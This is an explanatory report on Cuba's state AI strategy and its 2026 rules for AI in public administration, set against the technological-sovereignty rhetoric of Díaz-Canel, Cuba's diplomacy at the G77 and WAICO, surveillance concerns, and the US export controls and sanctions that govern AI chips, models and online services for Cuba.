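# Cuba's state AI strategy under the US embargo and export controls

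## What Cuba means by technological sovereignty, at home and abroad

Cuba is a socialist state of roughly ten million people, and the Communist Party is its only legal party. Miguel Díaz-Canel is both the party's first secretary and the country's president. The Ministry of Communications (MINCOM) leads the national AI strategy, which the government adopted in 2024. In November 2026, the government followed it with rules for using AI in public administration. ETECSA, the state telecommunications company, sells Cubans telephone and internet service.

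The United States has banned most trade and finance with Cuba since 1962. Americans call the ban the embargo, while the Cuban government calls it the blockade (*bloqueo*) to convey its view that the measures also scare off companies and banks in third countries. President Barack Obama loosened the restrictions, and President Donald Trump began tightening them again in January 2025. The US government wants regime change in Cuba, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has accused the Cuban authorities of keeping American aid from the population.

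US pressure on Cuba rose sharply in 2026. In early January US forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Cuba stopped receiving the Venezuelan oil it relied on. On 29 January Trump signed an order threatening tariffs on countries that supply Cuba with oil, and in February the United States began stopping tankers. Cuba's power grid collapsed on 16 March, and in mid-May the energy ministry warned that the country had run out of oil and diesel. On 23 July Rubio announced further measures against Cuba's energy, trade and medical missions. That same day, Díaz-Canel visited Havana's science and technology park and urged managers to link state and private firms in research projects, according to Cubadebate's *Visita Presidente cubano Parque Científico Tecnológico de La Habana* (2026). *Díaz-Canel's Visit to Matanzas Highlights AI Initiatives Amidst Ongoing Crisis* (Garcia, 2026) describes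 a similar tour in September in Matanzas, where power cuts were lasting more than 24 hours.

### The term and the argument for it

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to choose, run and maintain the technology it depends on without another state being able to cut it off. The phrase appeared in official Cuban documents before the government became enthusiastic about AI. Party guidelines that parliament endorsed in 2017 mention it in connection with cybersecurity. Increasing technological sovereignty is also a stated purpose in the preamble to the Consejo de Estado's *Decreto-Ley No. 370 “Sobre la informatización de la sociedad en Cuba”* (2018), a general law on computing and the internet.

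Díaz-Canel treats technological sovereignty both as a right that Cuba claims and as a goal it must work toward. In a speech in Varadero on 13 March 2025 to a youth summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, he called for a declaration that all countries may acquire and develop technology "de manera soberana", free of outside interference and economic blockades (Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, 2025, *Discurso pronunciado por Miguel Mario Díaz-Canel Bermúdez*). In May 2026, he met professors at the University of Havana to review their AI projects. According to the Presidency's summary, which appears in CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel calls for the acceleration of the creation of a Cuban AI* (2026), AI is changing every part of society and Cuba must therefore "accelerate its steps toward national sovereignty".

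Both uses rest on a three-step argument. The first step is that anyone who depends on a technology must take its supplier's wishes into account. On 19 March 2025 Díaz-Canel told foreign visitors to the Patria Colloquium, a political gathering in Havana, that AI is not neutral and that a struggle for power lies behind every algorithm and every training process. In the same remarks, which MINCOM published, he said that the people who once colonised territory now want to control the world through AI. The G77's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023), which developing countries agreed at a summit in Cuba, makes a similar point more mildly. It says that states that dominate information technology should not use their lead for "containment and suppression" of other countries' development.

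He then cites the embargo as proof that a supplier will use its power. Unlike most governments, Cuba's has never had access to American technology on normal terms. Díaz-Canel Bermúdez (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Miguel Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, President of the Republic of Cuba*, complained that US policy closes many scientific websites to Cuban researchers. In Varadero he extended the complaint to everyday activities such as getting a mobile phone, downloading an app, opening a site or playing a game. A Cuban statement that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put online calls the blockade the main obstacle to developing or adapting advanced technology. How much of this US law requires and how much comes from companies' caution is a separate question, but his basic point that a supplier will use its power is hard to dispute, since the purpose of an embargo is to withhold trade.

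Díaz-Canel concludes that Cuba must build its own capacity, and he emphasizes the role of its people. At a meeting on the AI strategy on 13 January 2025, he said that Cuba lacks the infrastructure but has "sufficiently prepared human capital to move forward", as translated in OnCubaNews' *Government affirms it is working to “advance in the incorporation”* (2025). He added that Cuba should aim to be among the leaders in AI, at least in Latin America and the Caribbean. CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel wants to use artificial intelligence to emancipate Cuba* reports that he soon afterwards told his advisory council on AI that the field "is about knowledge and preparation", and compared it to biotechnology, where he said Cuba had caught up with the world in a short time. In 2023 he had called Cuba's own COVID-19 vaccines the best expression of how science protects the country's sovereignty.

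This last step is the weakest of the three. The vaccines do show that a poor country under embargo can turn scientific training into a working product. But much of the cost of AI lies in specialised chips, which Cuba does not make, and in the steady electricity to run them. Good engineers can adapt a model that somebody else has trained, but they cannot make up for missing hardware. The same premises could also lead a government that fears a cut-off to look for several foreign suppliers instead of one, and much of Cuba's technology diplomacy is an effort to do that.

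### Sovereignty, self-sufficiency and control

Cuba can have technological sovereignty in this sense while using technology made elsewhere. The clearest example is free software, which programmers all over the world write. Anyone with a copy may run, study, change and share it, so no foreign government can take it back. An article that MINCOM published sums up its advantages for Cuba as "four S's": first sovereignty, then social adaptability, sustainability and security. The government has also pursued self-sufficiency. OnCubaNews' *Cuba respalda aplicaciones y servicios informáticos nacionales en nuevas normativas* described the rules that took effect in 2019 as a boost for Cuban applications and services. But in Varadero, Díaz-Canel also asked richer countries to transfer technology, which would make little sense if the government aimed to do without theirs.

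Article 68 of Decree-Law 370 makes it an offence to host a website on servers abroad, except as a copy of a main site in Cuba. Progreso Weekly's *Cuba’s new rules for information and communications technologies* called this clause one of the most controversial in the law. The clause keeps websites within reach of Cuban courts and inspectors. It does little for the supply of technology, because a server in Havana still needs imported parts, and a Cuban institution whose only copy of its data is in a city without power might well be safer with another copy overseas. The professors who met Díaz-Canel in May 2026 talked about the strategic value of having national data. This is best read as a concern about possessing data, since a developer training a model on Cuban Spanish needs Cuban text, wherever it is stored.

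Control of information is harder to separate from technological sovereignty because Cuban officials link the two, although a state could master its own technology and still let its citizens read and publish freely. The preamble to Decree-Law 370 lists technological sovereignty alongside national defence, resistance to cyberattacks and protection of the achievements of the "Estado Socialista". An official defence of the rules on MINCOM's website cites guidance on using the technologies they cover for political and ideological work and against subversion. Another MINCOM piece answers a question about individual rights by saying that the law guarantees people access and participation, and adds that the right to the internet comes with a duty to help defend the country. CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel says that Cuba accepts the challenge of social media* reports that when Díaz-Canel spoke of fighting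 to win on social media, his communication plans included an agreement with Russia on AI. A rule that officials justify by sovereignty may therefore do more to control information, and whether it does can be judged only from the rule's content.

Cuba's ties with China are a hard test of its definition of technological sovereignty, because Chinese suppliers are allowed to provide what American ones are not. In January 2025 a professor from the University of Camagüey told Díaz-Canel of a plan with Chinese universities for an international AI research institute. In November 2026 Alejandro Gómez, vice-president of the state news agency Prensa Latina, argued at a media summit in Beijing that countries of the Global South need support with infrastructure, training and tools to move towards digital sovereignty. *Cuba defiende soberanía digital y acceso igualitario a la IA* (Diez Millán, 2026) reports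 that Gómez also sought cooperation with foreign media, particularly Chinese outlets, which suggests he sees foreign help as a way to achieve sovereignty.

Reliance on China can meet the definition of technological sovereignty for software that Cuba holds and understands, but mostly fails it for hardware. Some Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A copy on a Cuban machine keeps working whatever Beijing later decides, and Cuban engineers can modify it. If Cubans can reach a Chinese model only over the internet, its owner can close their account. Servers and network equipment would keep working for a while after a dispute, but would then need spare parts and updates. China's current friendliness makes a cut-off less likely, but China could still impose one. Díaz-Canel did not raise this problem in his March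 2025 speeches, in which he warned about the United States and the heirs of the colonial powers.

### The critics and the government's reply

Critics object less to the definition than to how the government uses the phrase. In December 2024, CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel calls for the application of artificial intelligence to address issues* dismissed the president's interest in AI as one more attempt to mask the crisis. It argued that a state with total control of telecommunications could hardly carry out an advanced technology strategy without opening up its economy and society. CiberCuba is a news site hostile to the government, which it calls a regime, but it gives specifics. By its figures, fewer than 8% of Cuban households have an internet connection, not counting people who go online only by phone. Since ETECSA changed its prices in May 2025, customers can buy 6 gigabytes for 360 pesos but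 must pay for more in foreign currency, in a country where the minimum wage is 2,100 pesos a month. In February 2026, Estonia suspended funding for Cuba Digital, a project backed by three million euros from the European Union, citing the contradiction between the project's modernising aims and the island's politics.

The government replies that the blockade explains the shortages and that Cuba has achieved results despite it. In Varadero, Díaz-Canel pointed to the Joven Club, neighbourhood computer centres that Fidel Castro founded when few Cubans owned a computer, and whose courses more than five million young people have completed. At the January 2025 meeting, experts reported that the Ministry of Justice had used AI to issue more than 2.5 million certificates automatically since 2023, about 30% of all requests. This is the government's own figure, and one of the few it gives for a system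 in use. It is better evidence of practical value than of independence from foreign suppliers.

By then the government's own scientists had conceded part of the critics' case. In February 2023 members of the Cuban Academy of Sciences told Díaz-Canel that the country had a stable community of AI researchers but few products to show for it. They blamed weak links between research and industry, a lack of jobs that used AI skills, and the absence of a national strategy, as MINCOM reported. None of these problems comes directly from US policy. Díaz-Canel agreed that many databases in the country lay unused, and late in 2024 he told his ministers, "Let's stop talking about digital transformation and start showing concrete projects." The embargo explains much of what Cuba cannot buy, but not ETECSA's monopoly, Article 68 or the unused databases. It is partly responsible for the shortage of foreign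 currency behind ETECSA's prices.

The slogan has nevertheless continued to spread. In November 2025, MINCOM (2025) presented a new AI consortium of universities, companies and state bodies as a sign of the country's commitment to "soberanía digital". The launch took place at the Havana trade fair, on a stand that MINCOM advertised as an immersive space for technological sovereignty.

### The Havana summit of 2023

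Abroad, Cuba makes the same case on behalf of poor countries. Its best platform came in 2023, when it chaired the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations that now has 134 members and often acts with China. In January of that year, David Adler, the coordinator of a left-wing network, told a congress in Havana that delegates wanted to secure "science and technology sovereignty", according to Progressive International (2023). The bloc's leaders met in the city on 15 and 16 September to discuss science, technology and innovation.

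Accounts of the attendance differ a little. China Daily (2023) attributed the final declaration to more than 130 countries and regions, nearly the whole membership. The G77 (2023) counted delegations from 116 countries: 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 46 in Africa, 34 in Asia and three in Europe. They included 31 heads of state and government. UN Secretary-General Guterres also attended and, in *Science, Technology, Innovation ‘Can Forge Solidarity, Solve Common Problems’*, congratulated Cuba on a successful presidency of the group.

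Díaz-Canel opened the summit by describing how unevenly knowledge is distributed among countries. Ten economies hold 90% of the patents in advanced digital manufacturing, he said, and the G20 countries account for 93% of spending on research and development. Rich countries also recruit professionals whom poor countries have paid to train, a transfer he valued at far more than official aid.

In the 47-paragraph declaration that followed, the leaders reject unilateral sanctions against developing countries and laws that reach beyond a state's own borders, saying such measures "severely impede" science and technology (paragraph 8). They also reject technological monopolies (paragraph 10) and oppose any restriction on developing countries' access to the materials, equipment and technology of computing and communications (paragraph 33). They look to an international framework that would give these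 countries preferential access to advanced technologies (paragraph 39). AI appears once, at the end of paragraph 31, where the leaders ask for conditions to ensure its "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use".

The declaration was good for Cuba, though it did not go as far as Cuba's own position. More than a hundred governments had accepted that sanctions hold back science, one of the premises of Díaz-Canel's argument. But the declaration does not name the United States or use the word "sovereignty", and it mentions Cuba mainly to thank it for hosting. Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* found other gaps, including cybersecurity and the digital public infrastructure that India had championed at the G20.

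The leaders agreed on procedural next steps, including reviving a dormant consortium on science for the South and holding regular meetings of their science ministers. They asked the UN General Assembly to hold a high-level event on the subject in its 80th session, which opened in September 2025, and declared 16 September the Day of Science, Technology and Innovation in the South. In later talks on the UN's Pact for the Future, the G77 called the many qualifications that negotiators had attached to technology transfer unacceptable. Such declarations are not binding, and this one did not stop the United States from tightening the embargo sixteen months later.

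### From UNESCO to Shanghai

Cuba's position on AI ethics is mainstream. Along with all other UNESCO member states, it adopted the organisation's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In 2023 UNESCO launched its readiness assessment in Cuba, which examines how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically. Anne Lemaistre, director of UNESCO's Havana office, later called the exercise valuable mutual learning and praised Cuba's political commitment and emerging AI sector, in a speech that MINCOM reported. Lemaistre cited no findings, so this diplomatic praise doesn't show how prepared Cuba is. Cuban ministers use similar language. At a UNESCO literacy meeting in Mexico in September 2026, Education Minister Naima Trujillo compared the dilemmas of AI to those of nuclear technology and called human intelligence irreplaceable, in an interview that appears in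 Cuba.cu's *Cuba llama en cumbre de la Unesco a poner el humanismo* (2026).

UN voting records add little evidence of Cuba's position on AI, because the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on the subject, an American draft in March 2024 and a Chinese one in July 2024, without a vote. Cuba's position on autonomous weapons is firmer. It has for years supported a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

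Cuba has a loose link with BRICS, the group led by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It became a partner country in January 2025. A month earlier, Havana's science and technology park and the University of Informatics Sciences (UCI) had joined a network of AI organisations from BRICS and other countries, whose backers include Russia's state-owned Sberbank. According to Guerrillero, a provincial state newspaper, the network is a voluntary, informal community that owns nothing and takes on no rights or obligations in its own name, and its members are not liable for one another's obligations. The park's president, Rafael Luis Torralbas, proposed a common fund for research projects and hoped for access to finance. Membership can bring contacts and advice, but it does not entitle Cuba to chips from anyone.

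The Cuban state itself has since joined a more formal intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Cuba among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil and Venezuela.

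The next day, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the same city, Communications Minister Mayra Arevich said WAICO should close the technological gap between the Global South and developed countries, respect each nation's sovereignty without restriction and work with existing multilateral forums, according to Prensa Latina's *Cuba defende na China uma governança multipolar e inclusiva da IA* (2026). Arevich listed weak digital infrastructure, a shortage of specialists and the risk of technological dependence as problems that many developing countries share, and promised that Cuba would argue for AI governance that opposes technological monopolies. China will host the organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the agreement as committing members to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions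 no equipment or money for them.

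## The 2024 AI strategy and the 2026 rules for public administration

Cuba's AI strategy is part of a wider plan to digitise the state and the economy. *Las cooperativas cubanas ante la transformación digital* (Rodríguez Musa and Hernández Aguilar, 2025) traces that plan to Communist Party guidelines of 2011, which made the computerisation of society a national priority, to proceed as fast as the economy could afford. In December 2021 the National Innovation Council, which Díaz-Canel heads and which advises him, concluded that the work had to go faster. According to MINCOM, the council agreed that a Digital Transformation Policy should be drafted, which would lead to a Digital Agenda running to 2030.

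Work on AI began separately. Officials at the Ministry of Higher Education started discussing the need for AI systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, Rafael Bello, a professor at the Central University of Las Villas, recalled in a talk reported by MINCOM. A project to write a national strategy followed. In February 2023 Bello and Yailé Caballero of the University of Camagüey, who both lead regional branches of the Academy of Sciences, told Díaz-Canel that Cuba still had no such strategy. Another academician, Luis Montero, argued that AI could not spread widely until the country had a stable nationwide database. MINCOM reported that Díaz-Canel replied that work on a strategy had to start at once and asked for lawyers to take part. He wanted the strategy first, then a public policy based on it, and then legal rules.

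The government approved the strategy in 2024 as a companion to the Digital Transformation Policy and the Digital Agenda. The ministry published all three in one document, available on a page titled *Transformación Digital. Política y Agenda 2030*. Communications Minister Mayra Arevich has called the agenda the roadmap for carrying out the policy, according to ETECSA.

Official accounts agree on the year of approval but are vague about who gave it. *Contribution by Cuba to the CSTD 2024-2025 priority theme* (UNCTAD, 2024), a Cuban government paper for a UN panel in October 2024, dates the approval of all three texts to recent months and names no approving body. First Vice-Minister Ernesto Rodríguez did not name one either in his 2025 remarks to a Caribbean internet forum, which MINCOM published. According to the UN panel paper, MINCOM did approve a strategy called IADES, led by the University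 of Camagüey, but the paper elsewhere describes IADES as a project through which researchers share knowledge. IADES was probably the academic groundwork for the national strategy, which would fit Bello's account. The Council of Ministers, Cuba's cabinet, is the most likely source of the final approval, because its Agreement 5115 of 24 May 2024 made MINCOM the lead body for digital transformation. *Cuba publica la metodología para la transformación digital* (Cubadebate, 2026) cites that agreement without saying whether it covered the AI strategy.

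Arevich presented the strategy to Díaz-Canel on 13 January 2025, when it was already government policy.

### What the strategy contains

The OECD's database of national AI policies has an entry on Cuba, *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Cuba* (2026), which lists six axes of work: human capital, public administration, scientific research and innovation, AI products and services, law and ethics, and communication with the public. Bello gave details on some of these in the talk. Under human capital, schools and universities are to bring AI into the curriculum at every level. In public administration, the aim is to redesign procedures so that they are digital from start to finish. Researchers are to concentrate on problems where AI could serve sustainable development and what Bello called technological independence.

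The strategy's priority sectors are agriculture, health, education, transport, water supply, tourism, industry and public administration. The list is long for a country that, according to the strategy, has capable researchers but few developers and few AI products, and whose universities have only begun to work with industry. The academicians gave Díaz-Canel a very similar diagnosis in 2023. Bello added that Cuba had no clear policy for handling data.

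MINCOM runs the strategy, coordinates the other ministries and appoints an advisory council on AI. It must also assess the economic and social effects and report on progress every year, as part of a review of the whole Digital Transformation Policy. How well this works is hard to judge. The OECD's April 2026 entry records that nobody had evaluated the strategy and no results were public, although almost two years had passed since MINCOM took charge of digital transformation.

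The entry includes expected results in areas such as regulation, training and research, but no budget, numerical target or deadline. A summary may omit these details, but a MINCOM report on the January 2025 meeting was no more precise, with new projects promised in the short, medium and long term.

The strategy calls for ethical principles, legal and technical standards, and protocols for managing the dangers of misuse. It says AI systems should respect fundamental rights, protect personal data, and be safe, transparent, explainable and free of discrimination. Bello's version adds that they should not harm the environment and should be traceable, meaning that someone can reconstruct how a system reached a result. Most of this matches the UNESCO recommendation that Cuba adopted in 2021. These provisions concern the harm that a system might do to the people it is used on. As summarised, they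 set goals for later rules but include no test that a system must pass before an office may use it.

### Resolution 24/2026, step by step

A wider economic reform prompted those rules two years later. On 17 June 2026 the party's Central Committee approved 176 "transformations" of Cuba's economy and society. Díaz-Canel Bermúdez (2026), in *Cuba no necesita más dilaciones, necesita soluciones*, presented them as a response to tightened US sanctions and the resulting hardship. Vice-Minister of Communications Aylin Febles, quoted by Jouli in *Cuba* (2026), said that number 165 called for the new rules on digital government.

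MINCOM's Resolution 24/2026 appeared in the official gazette on 17 November 2026 and took effect on 24 November. It is a 19-page method that ministries and local governments must follow when they digitise their work and introduce AI. The most detailed account is *Entre apagones y oficinas sin recursos* (2026), published by 14ymedio, an independent Cuban news site critical of the government.

Each institution starts by taking stock of its equipment, staff and databases. It sets up a group to direct the change and specialist teams to carry out projects. The head of the institution must chair the group. The institution also has to draw up its own investment plans and budgets.

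One of the resolution's principles is "Primero los datos, la IA después" (data first, AI afterwards), which is sensible because an AI system trained on incomplete or contradictory records will reproduce their faults. Institutions must check whether their systems can exchange data with those of other bodies, and must assess the use of the Ficha Única del Ciudadano, a single record for each citizen.

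The timetable runs to 2030. Institutions are to organise their data and train their officials in 2026 and 2027, then run pilot systems in 2028. In 2029 and 2030, successful uses should spread to more administrative procedures. The early applications include virtual assistants that answer questions and help people with paperwork, programs that make predictions to support officials' decisions, and automatic anomaly detection. Later, the method allows for tools that carry out tasks without continuous supervision and coordinate work between institutions.

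Two provisions put technological sovereignty into practice. Data about citizens and the administration must stay on national infrastructure or on infrastructure governed by "sovereign agreements", and the Cuban state must be able to audit and control any AI system that an institution uses. Together, these provisions would make it hard for an office to enter citizens' files into a commercial chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers. An open-weight model on a Cuban machine fits them much better, since Cuban engineers can test it freely.

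The data rule's strictness will depend on what counts as a sovereign agreement. A contract for servers in China might qualify, although Beijing could then cut Cuba off from its own records. CiberCuba's *Cuba opens ETECSA's data centers to foreign investment* (2026) reported that the June reforms also opened the company's data centres to foreign investors. A server in Havana would satisfy the rule on location even if a foreign investor had paid for it.

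The resolution also gives citizens a right to know when and how an institution uses AI in decisions that affect them, and it requires humans to supervise critical decisions. Institutions must identify jobs that the changes may make obsolete and retrain the workers concerned, though the text includes no estimate of how many.

MINCOM must evaluate the method around November 2027, a year after it takes effect. The first pilots are due in 2028, so MINCOM will be able to check whether offices have sorted their data and trained their staff, but not whether AI improves any public service.

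### Accountability and money

If a program flags a Cuban's application for a benefit as suspicious and an official then rejects it, the applicant may learn under the resolution that AI played a part. But 14ymedio found no procedure for demanding an explanation, correcting a mistake by the program or contesting the decision. Ordinary channels for complaints against the administration may still be open, but they would help only if the official hearing the complaint can find out what the program did and has the authority to overrule it.

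MINCOM wrote the rules, and its General Directorate of Informatics checks compliance with them, as Cubadebate also reported. The resolution provides for audits and periodic evaluations, but it creates no independent supervisor, does not require the findings to be published and sets no specific penalties for violations. A ministry that wants AI to spread therefore decides whether it is spreading safely, and citizens may never learn what it found. This is the resolution's most serious weakness, and sanctions do not explain it, because publishing an audit costs very little.

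Some of the same concerns exist inside the government. Aldama López and Rodríguez Díaz, writing from the Palace of the Revolution, the seat of Cuba's presidency, reviewed Cuban law, studied the health and energy ministries and interviewed 29 officials for *Gobernanza de datos para una inteligencia artificial generativa soberana y segura* (2026). They concluded that Law 149/2022, Cuba's personal data protection law, contains modern privacy principles but does not specifically address the risks of processing personal data with AI, and that it lacks technical safeguards for data used to train models that generate text or images.

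Aldama López and Rodríguez Díaz report that Cuba has no national strategy for governing data, that each institution applies its own criteria, and that information is held in separate systems that cannot easily exchange it. Medical research data could train specialised models once names are removed, but they remain inaccessible or poorly protected. State companies have no uniform way of classifying sensitive information, so some of it could end up in AI services that Cuba does not control. The two acknowledge that their interviews do not represent the whole public sector and that their own position in government may bias the results, though if anything that position makes their criticisms more credible.

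The journal accepted their article in April 2026, seven months before the resolution appeared. The resolution takes up part of their case by putting data first and requiring institutions to examine how their systems connect. It leaves out their proposals for independent audits and a ban on reusing data for new purposes without a person's explicit consent. Even under their plan, openness would depend on how the state classifies the data, but an independent auditor would still be a real check.

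The resolution also leaves funding unresolved. 14ymedio points out that it requires every institution to prepare a budget but allocates no funds and identifies no source for them. A methodological document need not include funding, and the government could still provide it. Without it, a town hall with failing computers and long blackouts could meet every requirement on paper without ever running a pilot.

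In a partial reply, Febles said that some of the steps need no electricity, according to *Cuba Sets Rules for AI in Government Offices* (Silva Santos, 2026). At a press conference, she described the resolution as a practical guide to "organisational and cultural change" that goes well beyond installing software. Her answer is fair for the first stage. During a power cut, an office can still list its procedures, drop pointless ones and decide who is responsible for which records, and many failed computer projects elsewhere might have gone better with this preparation. The answer is much weaker for 2028, when institutions are supposed to start running AI systems, and it does not address the lack of appeals or independent supervision.

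### Surveillance

These gaps matter most where the state uses AI to identify or investigate people, as Cuban officials have said it does. At the January 2025 meeting, according to MINCOM, experts told Díaz-Canel about results in defence and internal order, and reported notable progress in recognising faces and fingerprints for criminal investigations. The government's paper for the UN panel, which UNCTAD published, lists video surveillance and cybersecurity work by Datys, a Cuban organisation, among its examples of home-grown technology.

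Police in many countries match faces and fingerprints, and neither document shows that Cuba uses these tools against dissidents or to identify people passing street cameras. Nor do the documents include error rates, whose pictures are in the databases, or who may search them. The concern is therefore what the state could do without outsiders finding out. Defending the socialist state is already one of the purposes of Cuba's computing rules, and a single record for each citizen, shared among ministries, would make it easier to assemble a file on somebody. It would also spare people from submitting the same document to several offices. The requirement that the state be able to audit every AI system offers little protection, since the state would be checking itself.

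### Are the Justice Ministry's certificates AI?

The government's best example of AI in everyday use is the Ministry of Justice's certificate service, which issued 2.5 million certificates automatically, about 30% of requests. OnCubaNews reported that the ministry hoped to pass 80%. These figures imply more than eight million requests in about two years, of which almost six million still went through some other process. If the figures are right, the service has saved many people time.

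It is much less clear whether the system uses AI. OnCubaNews and MINCOM say only that it issues legal certificates automatically, without explaining how. A certificate usually confirms something already in a public register. For decades, ordinary software has been able to find such an entry, copy it into a standard form and add a digital signature by following fixed rules that a programmer wrote, without learning from data.

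AI could still do part of the job, such as reading old handwritten registers or working out that two differently spelled names belong to the same person. This would introduce a new kind of error, because a model can misread a name and produce a certificate that looks valid. The ministry could clarify AI's role by saying which steps, if any, use a trained model and how often it makes mistakes. The evidence so far credits the certificates' success to automation and digital registers, and the government has not yet shown that AI contributed.

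## What US law forbids and allows for AI chips, models and online services

Cuban institutions are due to run AI pilots in 2028. The pilots will need computers, models and possibly online services, and US law treats each of these differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control where goods, software and technology may go. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, which control whom people may deal with. Most exports to Cuba need permission from both agencies, though permission from one is sometimes enough.

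### The embargo rule and its openings

The central provision is section 746.2 of the EAR (eCFR, *§ 746.2 Cuba*). It requires a license to send any item covered by the EAR to Cuba, whether from the United States or a third country, and BIS's general policy is to deny applications. The requirement also covers software and technical knowledge. A foreign university may need a license to share US technology with a Cuban researcher on its own campus, but only if the technology is on BIS's list of controlled items.

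BIS generally approves telecommunications items that would improve communications to, from and among Cubans. It reviews items for education case by case, and the customer may be a Cuban state body if it provides services to the public. BIS generally refuses if the customer is the military, the police, an intelligence service, a state organisation that mainly earns revenue for the government, or a body on the State Department's list of restricted Cuban entities. A state university can therefore be a lawful customer, but approval is not guaranteed.

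Some items can go to Cuba under a license exception, which lets exporters ship without applying for a license. According to BIS's *Cuba export controls*, one exception covers consumer communications devices for individuals and independent organisations. State schools and hospitals cannot receive these devices, nor can certain government and party officials. A Cuban professor may therefore lawfully receive a device that the professor's department cannot. Another exception, Support for the Cuban People, helps private businesses and civil society but covers only items under the lightest controls. Donors can also send each eligible person one gift parcel a month, worth up to $800.

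On 4 March 2026, BIS narrowed these openings by suspending part of the Support for the Cuban People exception for any transaction that involves depositing foreign funds in a Cuban-owned bank. It said such deals risked mainly benefiting the government and its military or intelligence services. Sellers can still use the exception when payment does not go through a Cuban bank.

### Country Groups E:2 and D:5

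The EAR sort countries into groups, and many of the chip rules apply to a group rather than to named countries. Cuba is in Country Group E:2, for countries under a unilateral US embargo, and in D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. In July 2015, BIS removed Cuba from E:1, the group for countries that Washington regards as supporting terrorism, but left it in E:2, D:2, D:3 and D:5 (Federal Register, 2015). The State Department put Cuba back on its own list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2021, but the August 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which contains the groups, still lists Cuba in E:2 and not in E:1.

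Cuba's D:5 listing matters most for AI hardware, because advanced chips need a license to go to any D:5 country, or to a recipient anywhere else whose headquarters are in one. A supplier would need a license to send these chips to a Cuban company's branch in Panama, just as it would to send them to the head office. Cuba's E:2 listing mainly brings more foreign-made products under US control.

### How the rules reach products made abroad

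Under BIS's rules on scope, American items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so a distributor in Madrid needs the same license to ship them to Cuba as one in Miami. Goods made in other countries can also be subject to the EAR because of their American parts or the technology used to make them.

For parts, the test is how much of the product's value is controlled US content. The limit is 10% for Cuba and other countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, and 25% for most destinations, according to Shipping Solutions, a seller of export software. But BIS requires a license to send some powerful computers to Cuba if they contain certain controlled American chips, however small the chips' share of the computer's value.

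US foreign direct product rules can cover a product with no American parts if it comes directly from US technology or software, or from a factory that depends on them. According to BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, one version covers products under national security controls when they are going to countries in country groups D:1, E:1 or E:2, which include Cuba. A separate version for advanced AI chips applies to every destination. A chip that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes therefore still needs a US license for Cuba.

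### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country, but it treated some destinations much more favourably than others. The D:5 countries and Macau were in the strictest of three groups, the "countries of concern", commonly called Tier 3. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, but only for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

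The tier added almost nothing to Cuba's existing restrictions. Section 746.2 already required a license for every chip, and BIS had separately restricted advanced chips for companies from D:5 countries in 2023. The unpublished weights of an American model would almost certainly have needed a license too, since the EAR cover unpublished technology in the United States. Any effect on Cuba would have come indirectly, from worldwide licensing that made it easier for BIS to see where chips ended up.

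On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It sent a draft for White House review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress first. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told the GAO that the text would stay in the federal code until the department formally repealed it.

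BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Cuba gained nothing from the change, because the new rule did not amend the part of the EAR that contains the Cuba embargo and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored the earlier license requirements for chips going to D:5 countries. The rule removed the special control on model weights but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

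The new rule also restricts rented computing. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. BIS says it wants to stop foreign companies from using American chips remotely to train models that could help with weapons, espionage or disinformation. China is clearly the main target, since few Cuban institutions could pay for computing on that scale. OFAC's sanctions on dealings with Cuba still apply to sales below the threshold.

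### The sanctions of 2026

While BIS was rewriting its chip rules, the White House introduced new sanctions aimed at Cuba's foreign partners. Executive Order 14380, the January order on oil tariffs, declared the Cuban government a threat to US national security and foreign policy. Executive Order 14404, of 1 May, allowed sanctions on foreigners who work in parts of the Cuban economy that the Treasury selects.

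On 5 November the Treasury selected electronics, manufacturing, shipping and technology. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026) applies to any foreign person whom the State Department or the Treasury finds to "operate or have operated" in one of these sectors. The government must name such a company before it loses its US assets. But the text does not define the technology sector, set a minimum size of deal or exempt companies that have already left, so a foreign firm that once sold servers in Havana cannot easily tell whether it is at risk.

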